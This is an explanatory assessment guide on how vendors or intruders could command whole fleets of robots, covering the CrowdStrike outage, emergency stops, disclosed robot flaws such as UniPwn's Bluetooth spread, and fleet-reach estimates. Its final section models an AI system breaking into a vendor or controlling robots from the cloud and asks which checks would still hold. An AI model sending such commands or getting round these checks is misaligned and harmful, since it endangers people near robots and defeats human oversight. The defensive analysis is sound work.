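The best-measured example of a bad update comes from ordinary computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that businesses install to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small content files that helped Falcon recognise new kinds of attack skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly.

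On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file, which it withdrew 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. Over the 78 minutes, that is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute.

The underlying mistake dated from February, almost five months earlier, when CrowdStrike added a feature that was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests and the first content files accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed.

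Falcon's crash brought down the whole computer because part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls everything else. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others kept restarting or got stuck on the recovery screen. Geller (2026) reports in Cybersecurity Dive that the outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

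Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage. The computers crashed soon after receiving it, so a first stage of 1 per cent would have affected about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, provided CrowdStrike had waited for the results. Checking the file's origin wouldn't have helped, since it did come from CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike stressed that the file was configuration data, not code, but it still stopped the computers. Robots also receive such data, including maps, speed settings and the AI models that interpret camera images. A vendor may release its firmware carefully and still send new settings to every robot at once. The assessor should list each kind of file that can change the robot's behaviour and ask whether it goes through the same signing, testing and staged release as the firmware.

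### What changed after the outage

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops Falcon from reading beyond its list. It also began testing every content update before release and sending it to larger and larger groups of computers, pausing after each group to look for problems. Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

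Microsoft now requires members of its security partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike said it met the new standards.

Moving security programs out of the kernel has taken longer. In March 2026 Geller reported that customers might wait years for results. Microsoft's *What's next*, from November 17, 2026, announced the general release of a Windows platform that lets security companies rely less on the kernel. The companies still have to adapt their products to it, and some of the experts Geller interviewed doubted that the products could leave the kernel completely without becoming less able to stop attacks.

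Microsoft also introduced quick machine recovery, which can deliver repairs over the internet to computers that no longer start properly. It would have been useful in July 2024. But a recovery service is another way to change the software on many machines. If a robot has one, the assessor should add it to the inventory and test its signature check separately, because vendors can easily neglect a route they almost never use.

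A robot can also recover by itself if it keeps the previous version of its software in separate storage and returns to it when the new one fails to start. The assessor can test this by cutting the power halfway through an update. The robot should start again with one complete version or the other. However, the robot will keep new software that starts normally, even if that software then makes it walk into people.

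## Checking what the robot and its owner can refuse

A harmful command sent with the vendor's full authority can fail only if something on the robot blocks it or the owner has already closed the connection it uses.

### Limits that survive new software

Robots often refuse orders. A vacuum won't drive down a staircase if its sensors detect the drop, and a robot arm will reject a target outside its range. But most of these refusals come from software, and a restriction counts as a local limit only if it would still hold after every program on the robot was replaced.

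| Restriction | What enforces it | Could an update remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed the motors and gears can reach | The drive itself | No |
| Clutch that slips above a certain force | A mechanical part | No |
| Speed limit in a separate safety controller | A small computer with its own software | Only if updates can reach that computer |
| Speed or force cap in the settings | The main software | Yes |
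| Forbidden zone on the robot's map | The main software | Yes |
| Refusal of dangerous requests by an AI model | The model | Yes |

The safety controller needs the closest inspection. It measures the robot's speed independently and cuts the power if the robot moves too fast. If someone has to plug in a cable to change its settings, it can protect people even when the main software is malicious. Some vendors may call the speed limit "hardware" because it runs on a separate chip, even if that chip accepts new settings from the main computer.

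Makers can't always avoid this problem by fitting weaker motors. A robot vacuum needs very little force, but a humanoid that lifts 20 kg boxes has to be strong enough to hurt someone.

### A stop button and a stop message

A hardware emergency stop breaks the circuit that powers the motors, so it works whatever the robot's programs are doing. A software stop sends a message to a program, so it fails if the message doesn't arrive or the program doesn't act on it. A red button on the robot can be either kind, because some buttons only send a signal to the main computer.

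Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot has a physical stop button at the rear of its body and a software stop, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from DroneDeploy, whose software works with the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* explains that, for the software stop, one or more programs called endpoints must keep contacting the robot. If an endpoint misses its deadline or withdraws its permission, Spot turns off its motors. If the operator's tablet is the only endpoint and its battery dies, Spot stops without anyone sending an order.

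This stop protects people well against a lost connection but less well against a hostile operator. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the program that configures the stop also sets the number of endpoints and how often they must check in. An intruder with permission to change the configuration could presumably make their own program the only endpoint. The tablet's stop might then no longer work, though the physical button still should.

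The assessor also needs to know who can restart the robot. On Sawyer, a robot arm made by Rethink Robotics, someone must release the physical stop button before the arm will accept a reset. After a software stop, the arm needs only the reset command, so a remote intruder who could send that command could undo the stop. Yarbo's mowers may lack the protection of Sawyer's physical stop, since Makris said a remote command could release them after someone had pressed the emergency stop.

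People also have to be able to reach the button. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for its walking robot RBQ, shows the button at the rear, as on Spot. Someone facing an oncoming robot would have to get behind it to stop it. A handheld radio stop solves this, but it counts as a local limit only if its receiver can cut the motor power without relying on the main computer.

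### Why a walking robot is harder to stop

Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots and complex for four-legged ones. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and the company encourages developers to let it settle on the ground before cutting power.

Even a normal stop takes some space. Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume that the RBQ needs up to about 1 metre to stop on flat ground, and possibly more on a slope. UW Robot Learning's lab guide requires at least two people to be present when Spot is outdoors and bars everyone, including the operator, from standing downhill of it.

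Humanoids have further to fall than robot dogs. If a 60 kg humanoid loses power while standing and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than twice the energy of Sabouri's running robot dog. The floor would normally absorb most of this, but a child standing beside the robot might not be able to get out of the way.

A gentle stop depends on the balance software, which an attacker may have altered. A designer can combine a gentle stop with a power cut by adding a simple hardware timer. Pressing the button signals the software to make the robot kneel and starts the timer, which cuts the power two seconds later regardless of the software. If the software works normally, the robot is already on the ground by then. If an attacker controls the software, the robot falls when the power is cut, but at 3 metres per second it could travel 6 metres first. The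 delay should therefore be as short as safe kneeling allows.

Remote stop orders can also be dangerous, for example when a walking robot is carrying something down a staircase. A safer design would accept a remote order to kneel in a suitable place but let only someone beside the robot cut the power abruptly.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including tools and fences. The standard requires an emergency stop that overrides all other controls and removes power from the motors. The stop must last until someone resets it by hand, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

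The emergency stop can cut the power immediately or bring the robot to a controlled halt before cutting it. Both methods suit a factory arm bolted to the floor, which typically has brakes that spring closed when the power goes off. But a walking robot can topple if brakes lock its joints in the middle of a step.

ISO has therefore been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a draft in 2025. Without such a standard, a vendor can show that a humanoid's button removes motor power, as ISO 10218 requires, but the buyer may still not know whether it's safe to press with people nearby.

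The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, so manufacturers must treat unauthorized access to the controls as a safety issue as well as an IT one. But it doesn't specifically address harmful commands from the manufacturer or from someone with its credentials. The manufacturer assesses the risks of its own robot and may leave that case out.

A good safety rating doesn't account for someone deliberately changing the robot's software. A common target for a safety function is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate the function's failure rate from the failure rates of parts such as switches and chips, and often duplicate the circuits so that one fault can't disable the function. Someone who changes the software could disable both circuits at once if the same update reaches them.

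A buyer can ask for the manufacturer's risk assessment and check whether it covers an intruder who has the vendor's signing key. If it doesn't, the buyer can ask which of the listed protections would still work against such an intruder.

### The Vision 60's open control page

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, illustrates the risk of treating the stop as just another network command. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, a July 2026 advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

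The first flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in. From there they could watch through the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors, and pause or stop it, including with the emergency stop. The second flaw let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the legitimate operator stayed connected. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

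An operator in that position might see the robot walking towards someone and be unable to send a stop command. A button that breaks the motor circuit doesn't have this weakness.

INCIBE rates the severity of two of the flaws at 8.7 out of 10 and the other at 7.7, all much higher than the score for the Go1's hidden tunnel. But an attacker has to be on the robot's own or local network, so the advisory doesn't show that anyone could command every Vision 60 from one place. The Vision 60 is more alarming as a danger to someone standing near the robot, but the Go1, with its single key, raises more concern about how far a fleet-wide command could reach.

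ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), a database entry for an earlier Vision 60 flaw, lists Wi-Fi and 4G/LTE as ways to connect remotely. The assessor should test whether the control page can also be reached over 4G/LTE, or from a site network connected to the robot's Wi-Fi. INCIBE listed no fix in July, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported none on December 4. Until a fix is available, the owner has to keep strangers off the robot's network.

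### What an owner can block

Owners who can't change the robot can restrict its connections, at some cost.

| Owner's choice | Functions it can cost | How security fixes arrive | What the vendor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Easy control from a phone on the main network | As before | Everything it could do before |
| No internet access | Control from elsewhere, cloud speech and other online services | By cable, memory card or a brief reconnection, if the vendor allows it | Nothing live, but software already installed can still act |
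| Vendor's local mode | Remote viewing and possibly update notices | Depends on the design | Depends on which connections the mode closes |
| On-site fleet server | Some cloud-based analysis | The customer's staff load them | Supply software that the customer chooses to install |
| Customer-run gateway | Immediate remote repair | Through a session the customer opens, or from a visiting technician | Act while a session is open |

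A separate network is the cheapest option. It keeps an intruder on the robot away from the owner's computers, and keeps other infected devices away from the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, in the new public database of robot weaknesses, an attacker could exploit 167 of 255 over a network without logging in or any action by the user. But, as with Petach's mower, a separate network doesn't stop orders from outside.

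An owner can stop live orders by blocking all of the robot's internet connections. On Yarbo's customer forum, the thread *Remote connection away from home* describes a built-in 4G service that can put Yarbo's mower online without the owner's Wi-Fi. The owner has to switch off the 4G service too, and ideally check that it stays off after a restart.

How much the owner loses by taking a robot offline depends on where its software runs. *EMO Without Wi-Fi*, a user's post on Living AI's forum, lists what the company's small desktop robot can do without a connection. EMO still walks, avoids edges, dances and reacts to touch, but it can't recognise people, obey voice commands or hold a conversation. A buyer who wants a robot mainly to talk to would lose most of its value.

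Taking a robot offline also leaves its existing flaws unpatched. Someone who took a Unitree G1 offline in August 2026 would have missed September's Bluetooth fix, leaving the robot just as open to a Bluetooth attack from a person in the next room.

### The iLife vacuum that stopped working

In 2025, the engineer Harishankar said his iLife A11 vacuum stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to its maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum*. Technicians at the service centre reset its firmware and connected it to an open network, and it ran normally. It failed again on Harishankar's network, where the block was still in place.

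Harishankar concluded that "someone—or something—had remotely issued a kill command", but couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate punishment or automatic enforcement. He eventually got the vacuum running offline with custom hardware and his own programs.

If the disabling command came from outside, the block must have left some connection open, and a complete block might have kept the vacuum working. If the vacuum was programmed to shut down when it couldn't report, a complete block would have disabled it too. Resetting the firmware and then cutting every connection at once would help show which explanation is right.

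This is one owner's experience with one vacuum, so it doesn't show that iLife disables every robot whose owner blocks its reports. Tom's Hardware adds that many other brands use similar hardware, but they may not have the same shutdown function. Either explanation would still be serious for a business with a hundred robots. A vendor that can disable robots remotely can stop a fleet on purpose, and robots that shut down without their vendor's servers could all stop because of an outage or a bankruptcy.

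### Local modes, on-site servers and gateways

Vendors can design robots to make offline use easier. DJI introduced Local Data Mode for the Romo 2, the successor to the vacuum that exposed data from thousands of homes to Azdoufal. The owner first sets up the vacuum and maps the home over the internet. Contarino (2026) explains in *DJI ROMO 2 tiene le mappe fuori dal cloud* that switching on the mode then moves the maps to the robot and deletes them from DJI's servers. The vacuum can still clean, mop and avoid obstacles. Wilmot notes that only the Romo 2 has the setting so far, not the original Romo.

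It's less clear whether the mode also blocks incoming orders. According to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026), the mode cuts the phone app's internet connection. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* promises that the vacuum won't upload video or map data. A vacuum could meet both descriptions and still keep its own connection to a message broker, through which DJI could send commands. An assessor can record the vacuum's traffic with the mode on to see whether any connection remains.

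Neither Engadget nor Contarino explains how a Romo 2 in this mode gets security fixes. DJI (2017) introduced a mode of the same name for its drone app, and pilots who used it did not receive updated maps, flight-restriction information or notices of new firmware. If Romo owners have to go online to install an update, they will probably do so at different times. That would make it hard to command all their vacuums at once, although a harmful update could still stay inactive until a set date.

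A setting in an app is also easier to reverse than one in the robot's firmware. DJI has sold government customers drones with custom firmware that keeps Local Data Mode permanently on. The buyer would still need to know who can replace that firmware.

Boston Dynamics offers Orbit, its software for managing Spot robots, as a cloud service or on a server called Site Hub at the customer's premises. Customers can also install it on their own server. *Boston Dynamics Spot*, from the third-party directory Robots in Life, reports that Spot's walking, navigation and missions run on the robot, so it shouldn't need the cloud for a routine inspection. It also says that customers can switch off the performance data Spot sends to its maker, and that Spot shares service logs only when customers choose to.

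Some functions are harder to keep on site. According to Werner's *Boston Dynamics Updates Spot for Industrial Facility Inspection*, the 5.1 release improves inspection models that run in the cloud. A customer who cuts the cloud connection may therefore lose them. The customer's staff also have to load security fixes themselves, which a busy site may put off for months.

An on-site server can command many robots. Boston Dynamics' *Product News* describes how Orbit can send a bundle of updates to any number of robots at once. Someone who took over the server might be able to use this feature on all of one customer's Spots, but not on other customers' robots, and what they could install would depend on which updates the robots accept. On-site servers therefore reduce the maximum number of robots that could be commanded at once, but each customer has to protect its own server, and many will do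 this less well than Boston Dynamics.

Factories can use a gateway, a computer that they run between the robot arms and the internet. It collects readings such as motor temperatures and fault codes and passes on only those the factory has approved. The vendor can't connect directly to an arm. When an arm needs remote repair, the factory's staff open a session to that arm alone, watch what the vendor does, and close the session afterwards.

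For stronger protection, the factory can fit a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. The vendor can then receive fault reports but cannot send anything back. Repairs and security fixes require a technician on site, which can mean a longer stoppage. The technician's memory stick carries the vendor's software, so a harmful update could still get in, though one factory at a time.

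### A test for buyers

A buyer can check most of these claims on one robot before ordering more. The test needs a clear space and at least two people, one of them beside the stop button. They should remove any blades and, if the robot has legs, hang it from a frame.

The buyer first disconnects the robot from Wi-Fi, mobile data and Bluetooth, then uses it for several weeks, restarting it often. This shows which functions need the vendor and whether the robot stops working without a connection. While the robot is offline, the buyer sends it a harmless order through the vendor's app. Some message brokers store messages for offline devices, so when the robot reconnects, the buyer should check whether it carries out the order hours late.

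The buyer next tests whether the robot will refuse an order that breaks a limit. If the robot has a speed cap, the buyer sets it to a slow walking pace and remotely orders a slightly higher speed. If the robot refuses, the buyer tries to raise the cap remotely and repeats the order. If the robot then goes faster, the cap is only a setting that anyone with enough access can change.

The buyer then presses the physical stop while the remote operator keeps sending movement orders, and measures how far the robot travels. The operator tries to restart the robot while the button is still pressed, and it should not move. The buyer then releases the button without doing anything else, and the operator tries again. The robot should still not move until someone beside it resets it.

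A robot may pass a test of its stop button because its current software responds correctly to the button, and an update could change that. To find out whether the button would work against hostile software, the buyer needs the wiring diagram and an engineer who can confirm that the button cuts motor power without relying on any program that an update can replace.

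## Estimating how much of a fleet could be commanded at once

Tests on one or two robots show which orders a robot model accepts. To estimate how many robots would obey the same order at once, the assessor multiplies the number sold by three shares: the share that are online, the share of those that accept the order, and the share of those with enough charge and room to carry it out. The assessor then subtracts the robots that someone would stop in time.

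Suppose a vendor has sold 100,000 robots. If 60 per cent are online, 90 per cent of those accept the order, and 80 per cent of the remainder are charged and free to move, the calculation is:

100,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43,200 robots before anyone intervenes.

That is less than half of the robots sold, but 72 per cent of those online. An assessor should say whether a percentage is of robots sold or robots online, because a vendor could make its fleet look safer by counting thousands of robots that owners stopped using years ago.

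A 10 per cent error in any factor changes the result by 10 per cent, so it makes sense to work hardest on the factor with the widest range. If the share online is between 30 and 90 per cent, the result in this example ranges from 21,600 to 64,800. If the share accepting the order is between 80 and 95 per cent, the result ranges only from 38,400 to 45,600. The share online can also be tiny. When the researchers looked, two of the 1,919 devices that had ever used the Go1's hidden tunnel were active.

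### How many robots vendors have sold

Even the number of robots sold can be hard to establish. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone. The research firm IDC later put the world total at nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from a Chinese industry group, which said this was 97 per cent of the global total. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the group didn't disclose how it counted.

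Different definitions may explain part of the gap. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports sales of only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. That figure includes only robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. It excludes Unitree's G1, which is about 130 cm tall.

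A vendor's own filings are usually a better source than a market estimate. According to 廖, Unitree's prospectus shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. But heise reports that the researchers who took over the G1 put sales of that model alone at over 50,000 in their December 2025 talk. If so, Unitree would have had to ship about eight times as many humanoids before 2025 as it did during 2025, which is very unlikely in such a fast-growing market. An estimate of reach based on the 50,000 figure would probably be several times too high.

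The largest humanoid fleets are growing quickly. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped over 8,600 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 35 per cent of the world total, according to IDC. IDC expects global shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030.

IFR reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, far more than the almost 250,000 professional service robots, of which 117,500 transport goods. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are higher. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. These totals combine many vendors, but the assessor needs the number for one. Annual sales also leave out robots sold in earlier years that are still in use. A vendor that sells 20,000 robots a year, each of which lasts five years, ends up with about 100,000 in use.

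A large fleet can be less dangerous than a small one. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, less than a thousandth of the energy Sabouri calculated for a running robot dog. Someone who controlled a million vacuums could spy on many homes but would struggle to injure anyone.

### Spying, stopping and moving

The example's figure of 43,200 applies to an order to move. Other orders need different factors.

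| Order | Robots affected in the example | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Send camera pictures or sound | 54,000 at once, more over a week | The share online, and how long the spying goes unnoticed |
| Stop working | Up to 54,000, depending on the time of day | The share that accepts the order, and whether owners can restart the robots |
| Move | 43,200 | The share free to move, and how many people can intervene |

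A robot can spy while it sits on its charger, so the assessor leaves out the last share and gets 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 54,000. An intruder can also spy on different robots at different times. If 85 per cent of the robots connect at some point during a week, the intruder could collect data from 100,000 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 76,500 of them that week. Owners may never notice the spying, in which case the assessor subtracts nothing for their response.

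A stop order immediately disrupts only robots that are working. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot's X2 humanoids work more than 10 hours a day as shopping guides in ASDA stores. If every robot in the example worked 10 hours out of 24 and the hours were spread evenly, a stop order would interrupt about 22,500 of the 54,000. But an attacker can send the order in the middle of a trading day, when nearly all of a shop's robots may be working. If owners can restart their robots with a button, the outage lasts minutes. An order that damages the software can put all 54,000 out of use, including idle ones.

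For a movement order, each robot's physical situation matters more. A vacuum may be behind a closed door, and a legged robot may be hanging from a frame. People nearby can also pick up a vacuum or press a stop button, if the button works.

The vendor can limit all three orders by closing the channel, but only if it does so before the sender has reached every robot. Suppose an intruder sends a movement order to the 60,000 online robots at 1,000 a minute. If the vendor closes the channel after 20 minutes, the order has reached 20,000 robots, and about 14,400 of them move. If the server lets the intruder send all 60,000 messages in one minute, the vendor will have almost no time to react. Closing the channel also doesn't stop robots that have already received an order they can complete offline.

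### Why the factors depend on one another

Multiplying the shares gives an exact result only if the assessor measures each share among the robots that passed the previous step. In practice, the figures often describe the whole fleet and come from different sources, such as the vendor's servers and a survey of owners.

Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 robots, 60 per cent are online and 80 per cent are charged and free to move. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the fleet could meet both conditions. If 90 per cent of those robots accept the order, between 36,000 and 54,000 will move. The higher end is more likely for household robots, because one that its owner has stopped using usually has a flat battery and is offline. Some mowers may be closer to the lower end, because they have a good connection at the charging station and a poor one at the far side of the lawn.

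Security updates also make the factors depend on each other. Robots that are often online receive a fix first, so a few weeks after its release most of the vulnerable robots may be ones that rarely connect. Multiplying the shares measured before the fix would then overstate how many robots could be commanded at once. The fix doesn't reduce the number that someone with the vendor's own authority could command, because updated robots still accept that authority.

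The same figure for the share that accepts an order can also describe two different risks. An assessor might write 0.9 because one robot in ten has older software that ignores the order, or because all the robots have the same software and the order has a 90 per cent chance of working on it. Both estimates come to 43,200 robots. In the first case, the attacker can expect to move about that many. In the second, the attacker moves either all 48,000 or none, and 43,200 is only the average. Robots that share software are much more like the second case, and an insurer has to prepare for all 48,000 being moved.

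### Robots counted, controlled and inferred

Researchers who disclose a flaw usually have three different numbers, and news reports often mix them up.

| Disclosure | Robots counted | Robots controlled in a test | Robots inferred to be controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 tunnel (2025) | 1,919 connected at some point, 2 active | No number given | Any Go1 online |
| Pudu web service (2025) | None | No number given | Hundreds of thousands, from an estimate of robots in use |
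| UniPwn, several Unitree models (2025) | None | No number given | Any robot with the flaw and an attacker in Bluetooth range |
| Unitree G1 cloud service (2025) | None | No number given | Any G1 connected to the internet |
| DJI Romo (2026) | About 7,000 vacuums | One or two, by Azdoufal's account | About 7,000, before DJI blocked remote driving |
| Yarbo (2026) | More than 11,000 | A few | Any Yarbo online |
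| Shark (2026) | 1,517,605 serial numbers | One, using a certificate from another | 673,816 |
| UniBLEed, Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | None | Two in one room | Any G1 EDU with the flaw and an attacker in Bluetooth range |

The third number is usually the one in headlines because it is the largest and the closest to what readers want to know. But researchers can't legitimately test attacks on strangers' robots, so the headline may describe something nobody has done. IEEE Spectrum's headline about UniPwn described taking over fleets, while the researchers' published proof of concept rebooted a robot.

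Two successful tests are weak statistical evidence. Even if the two robots were a random sample, the result would show only that at least about 22 per cent of the fleet would accept the command, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The researchers' case rests mainly on all the robots working under the same rules, so it is weaker if they differ in firmware, regional servers or permissions.

A vendor could replace the inference with a measurement by sending a harmless order, such as playing a chime, to 300 robots chosen at random from those whose owners agree. If all 300 carried out the order, at least 99 per cent of consenting owners' robots would probably do so too. Owners who agree to a test may keep their robots connected more than others do, so the vendor should use its server records to find the share of the fleet that is online, counting robots connected in the same minute rather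 than over a whole day. It should also publish how many robots run each software version, so that others can estimate how many a flaw in the robots' own software would affect.

### Spread from one robot to the next

UniPwn, which Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov disclosed in September 2025, could spread without the vendor's servers. Every robot used the same encryption keys for the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi, and Makris had published those keys that July. According to IEEE Spectrum, a robot treated anyone who could encrypt one fixed word with the keys as an authorised user. It then accepted a Wi-Fi name and password from that person and ran, with root access, any commands hidden in them.

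An infected robot has a Bluetooth radio and can carry the same keys the attacker used, so it could attack the next robot in the same way. According to the advisory behind NVD's entry, someone at the scene of a police or bomb disposal operation could start this by taking over the robot sent towards them and walking it back to the others. Police and bomb disposal teams have reportedly used Unitree robots, and Makris was particularly concerned about Nottinghamshire Police in the UK, which had begun testing a Go2.

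Unitree told the researchers in July 2025 that a fix might take years. On September 29 it announced that it had completed most of its fixes, but as of October 7, according to the advisory, recent updates had not fixed this flaw. NVD lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 firmware up to 1.1.8 as vulnerable. Those were the newest versions the researchers tested, so later versions may also be vulnerable.

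The researchers claimed that infected robots could create a network of other robots without any action by users. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that the actual spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. It would also depend on distance, because Bluetooth often reaches only about 10 metres through walls and perhaps 100 in the open.

If 5,000 robots were spread evenly over a country of 250,000 square kilometres, an infected robot with a range of 30 metres would have only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of having another within reach. In practice, robots cluster in laboratories, shops and warehouses, so the infection could spread within a site but would reach another site only if someone carried a robot there.

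An infection could spread further on a crowded site. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots have been working at a theme park in Hengqin, China, since September 2026, though nothing suggests that they have a flaw like UniPwn. If 300 robots stood at random on a square site 500 metres across, each would have an average of 3.4 others within 30 metres, or 6 within 40 metres. Mathematicians have found that a chain can cross a large area of randomly placed points only if this average is above about 4.5. If the robots stood still, an infection with a range of 30 metres would therefore stall in small groups, while one with a range of 40 metres could probably reach most of the site. Robots that walked around would come within range of others and help the infection spread even at 30 metres.

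Infection spreading from robot to robot would still be slower than a central command. Crossing 500 metres in 40-metre steps takes at least 13 infections in a row, or 13 minutes if each takes one minute. A message broker can reach robots on several continents in seconds.

An attacker could combine the two methods by having each infected robot connect to a server the attacker controls and wait for commands. Bluetooth range would then limit only how fast the attacker could infect robots. After several months, one message from the server could command every infected robot that was online. Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated the first step in August 2024 by showing that someone within about 130 metres of an Ecovacs home robot could break in over Bluetooth and then keep control through the internet.

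The vendor would find such a network hard to remove. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine that blocks new firmware without the owner knowing. Any repair the vendor sent would then fail to install on the infected robots. Closing the vendor's channel would also not stop robots that were already in the attacker's network.

### Remote commands to machines in use

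In May 2024, intruders took remote control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in homes in several American cities, ABC News in Australia reported that October. They shouted racist abuse at a family in Minnesota through one vacuum's speaker and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles.

Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota break-in to credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other websites. The camera also had a four-digit PIN, but only the phone app checked it, so someone who sent requests without the app could bypass the PIN. Giese and Luedtke had demonstrated this weakness at a conference in December 2023.

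An attack of this kind reaches far fewer robots than one that exploits a missing ownership check, because it works only on owners who have reused a leaked password. If one owner in 200 had done so, the share of robots accepting the order in the example would fall from 0.9 to 0.005, and the attacker could move 240 robots instead of 43,200. The press reports identified only a few households, and the total number is unknown. The intruders also seem to have steered the vacuums in real time, which takes one person per robot.

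Remote stop commands have also worked over long distances. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and sent some of it more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. The combine harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. A combine harvester needs a driver, so it isn't a robot in the usual sense, but the lock used the same kind of connection that robots have.

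CNN's account of the lock came from a single local contact, who also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it. If the account is correct, the thieves couldn't refuse the order and had to look for a technical way around it. A legitimate owner would be in the same position if an intruder or a hostile government sent the order. The episode doesn't show that anyone could lock every Deere machine at once. A dealer may have permission to lock only the machines it sells, so an assessor would need to know how many machines each account can lock and whether an account at the manufacturer covers them all.

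### What a count of vulnerabilities leaves out

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. The security firm VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which covers data up to November 16.

Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, 897 describe weaknesses that someone could attack over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. Of the 255 records about robots themselves, 167 (65.5 per cent) describe weaknesses that someone could attack over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but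 stressed that this was its own analysis and not a record of attacks.

These figures suggest that weak authentication and slow repair are common in robotics, but they do not measure how many robots anyone could command. Each record counts once, whether the product sold ten units or a million. One vendor's missing ownership check could expose more robots than a hundred flaws in rarely used research software.

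A network attack may also require access to the local network, and many flaws let an attacker into only one robot at a time. Multiplying a vendor's sales by the 65.5 per cent figure would therefore not show how many of its robots would accept a fleet-wide command.

The totals also do not show how many of the easily attacked weaknesses remain unfixed. The group found no confirmed fix for 128 of the 255 records. Anywhere from 40 to 128 of these could be among the 167 that can be attacked without a login. Some vendors may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and some owners may not have installed available fixes.

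The database also reflects which robots researchers can get. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A vendor with no records in the database may have secure products, or it may sell a $200,000 machine that no independent researcher has examined.

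## Judging the risk when AI runs or captures the vendor's side

A robot can't distinguish a valid order sent by a person from one sent by an AI system. The assessor therefore has to ask how an AI system could end up sending orders to a whole fleet, and which of the earlier checks would still stop it.

### Three ways an AI system could command a fleet

An AI system could break into the vendor's systems from outside, as a human intruder would. The vendor could also authorize it to write and release updates or to run the fleet. Or it could be the model in the vendor's cloud that decides what the robots do.

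| Earlier check | AI that breaks in | AI with authority over updates or operations | AI model that controls robots from the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | Stops it if it has only one robot's credential | Doesn't stop it, because the vendor has given it access to every robot | Doesn't stop it, because the robots contact the model themselves |
| Signatures made with offline keys | Stop altered software unless it obtains enough keys | Stop it only if people examine what they sign | Don't apply, because the model's instructions aren't updates |
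| Staged release | Helps if it can't use the vendor's urgent route | Reveals faults that appear early | Helps only if the vendor also introduces new models in stages |
| Disconnecting the robot | Stops live orders but not installed software | Stops live orders but not installed software | Stops new instructions |
| Local limit | Holds | Holds | Holds |

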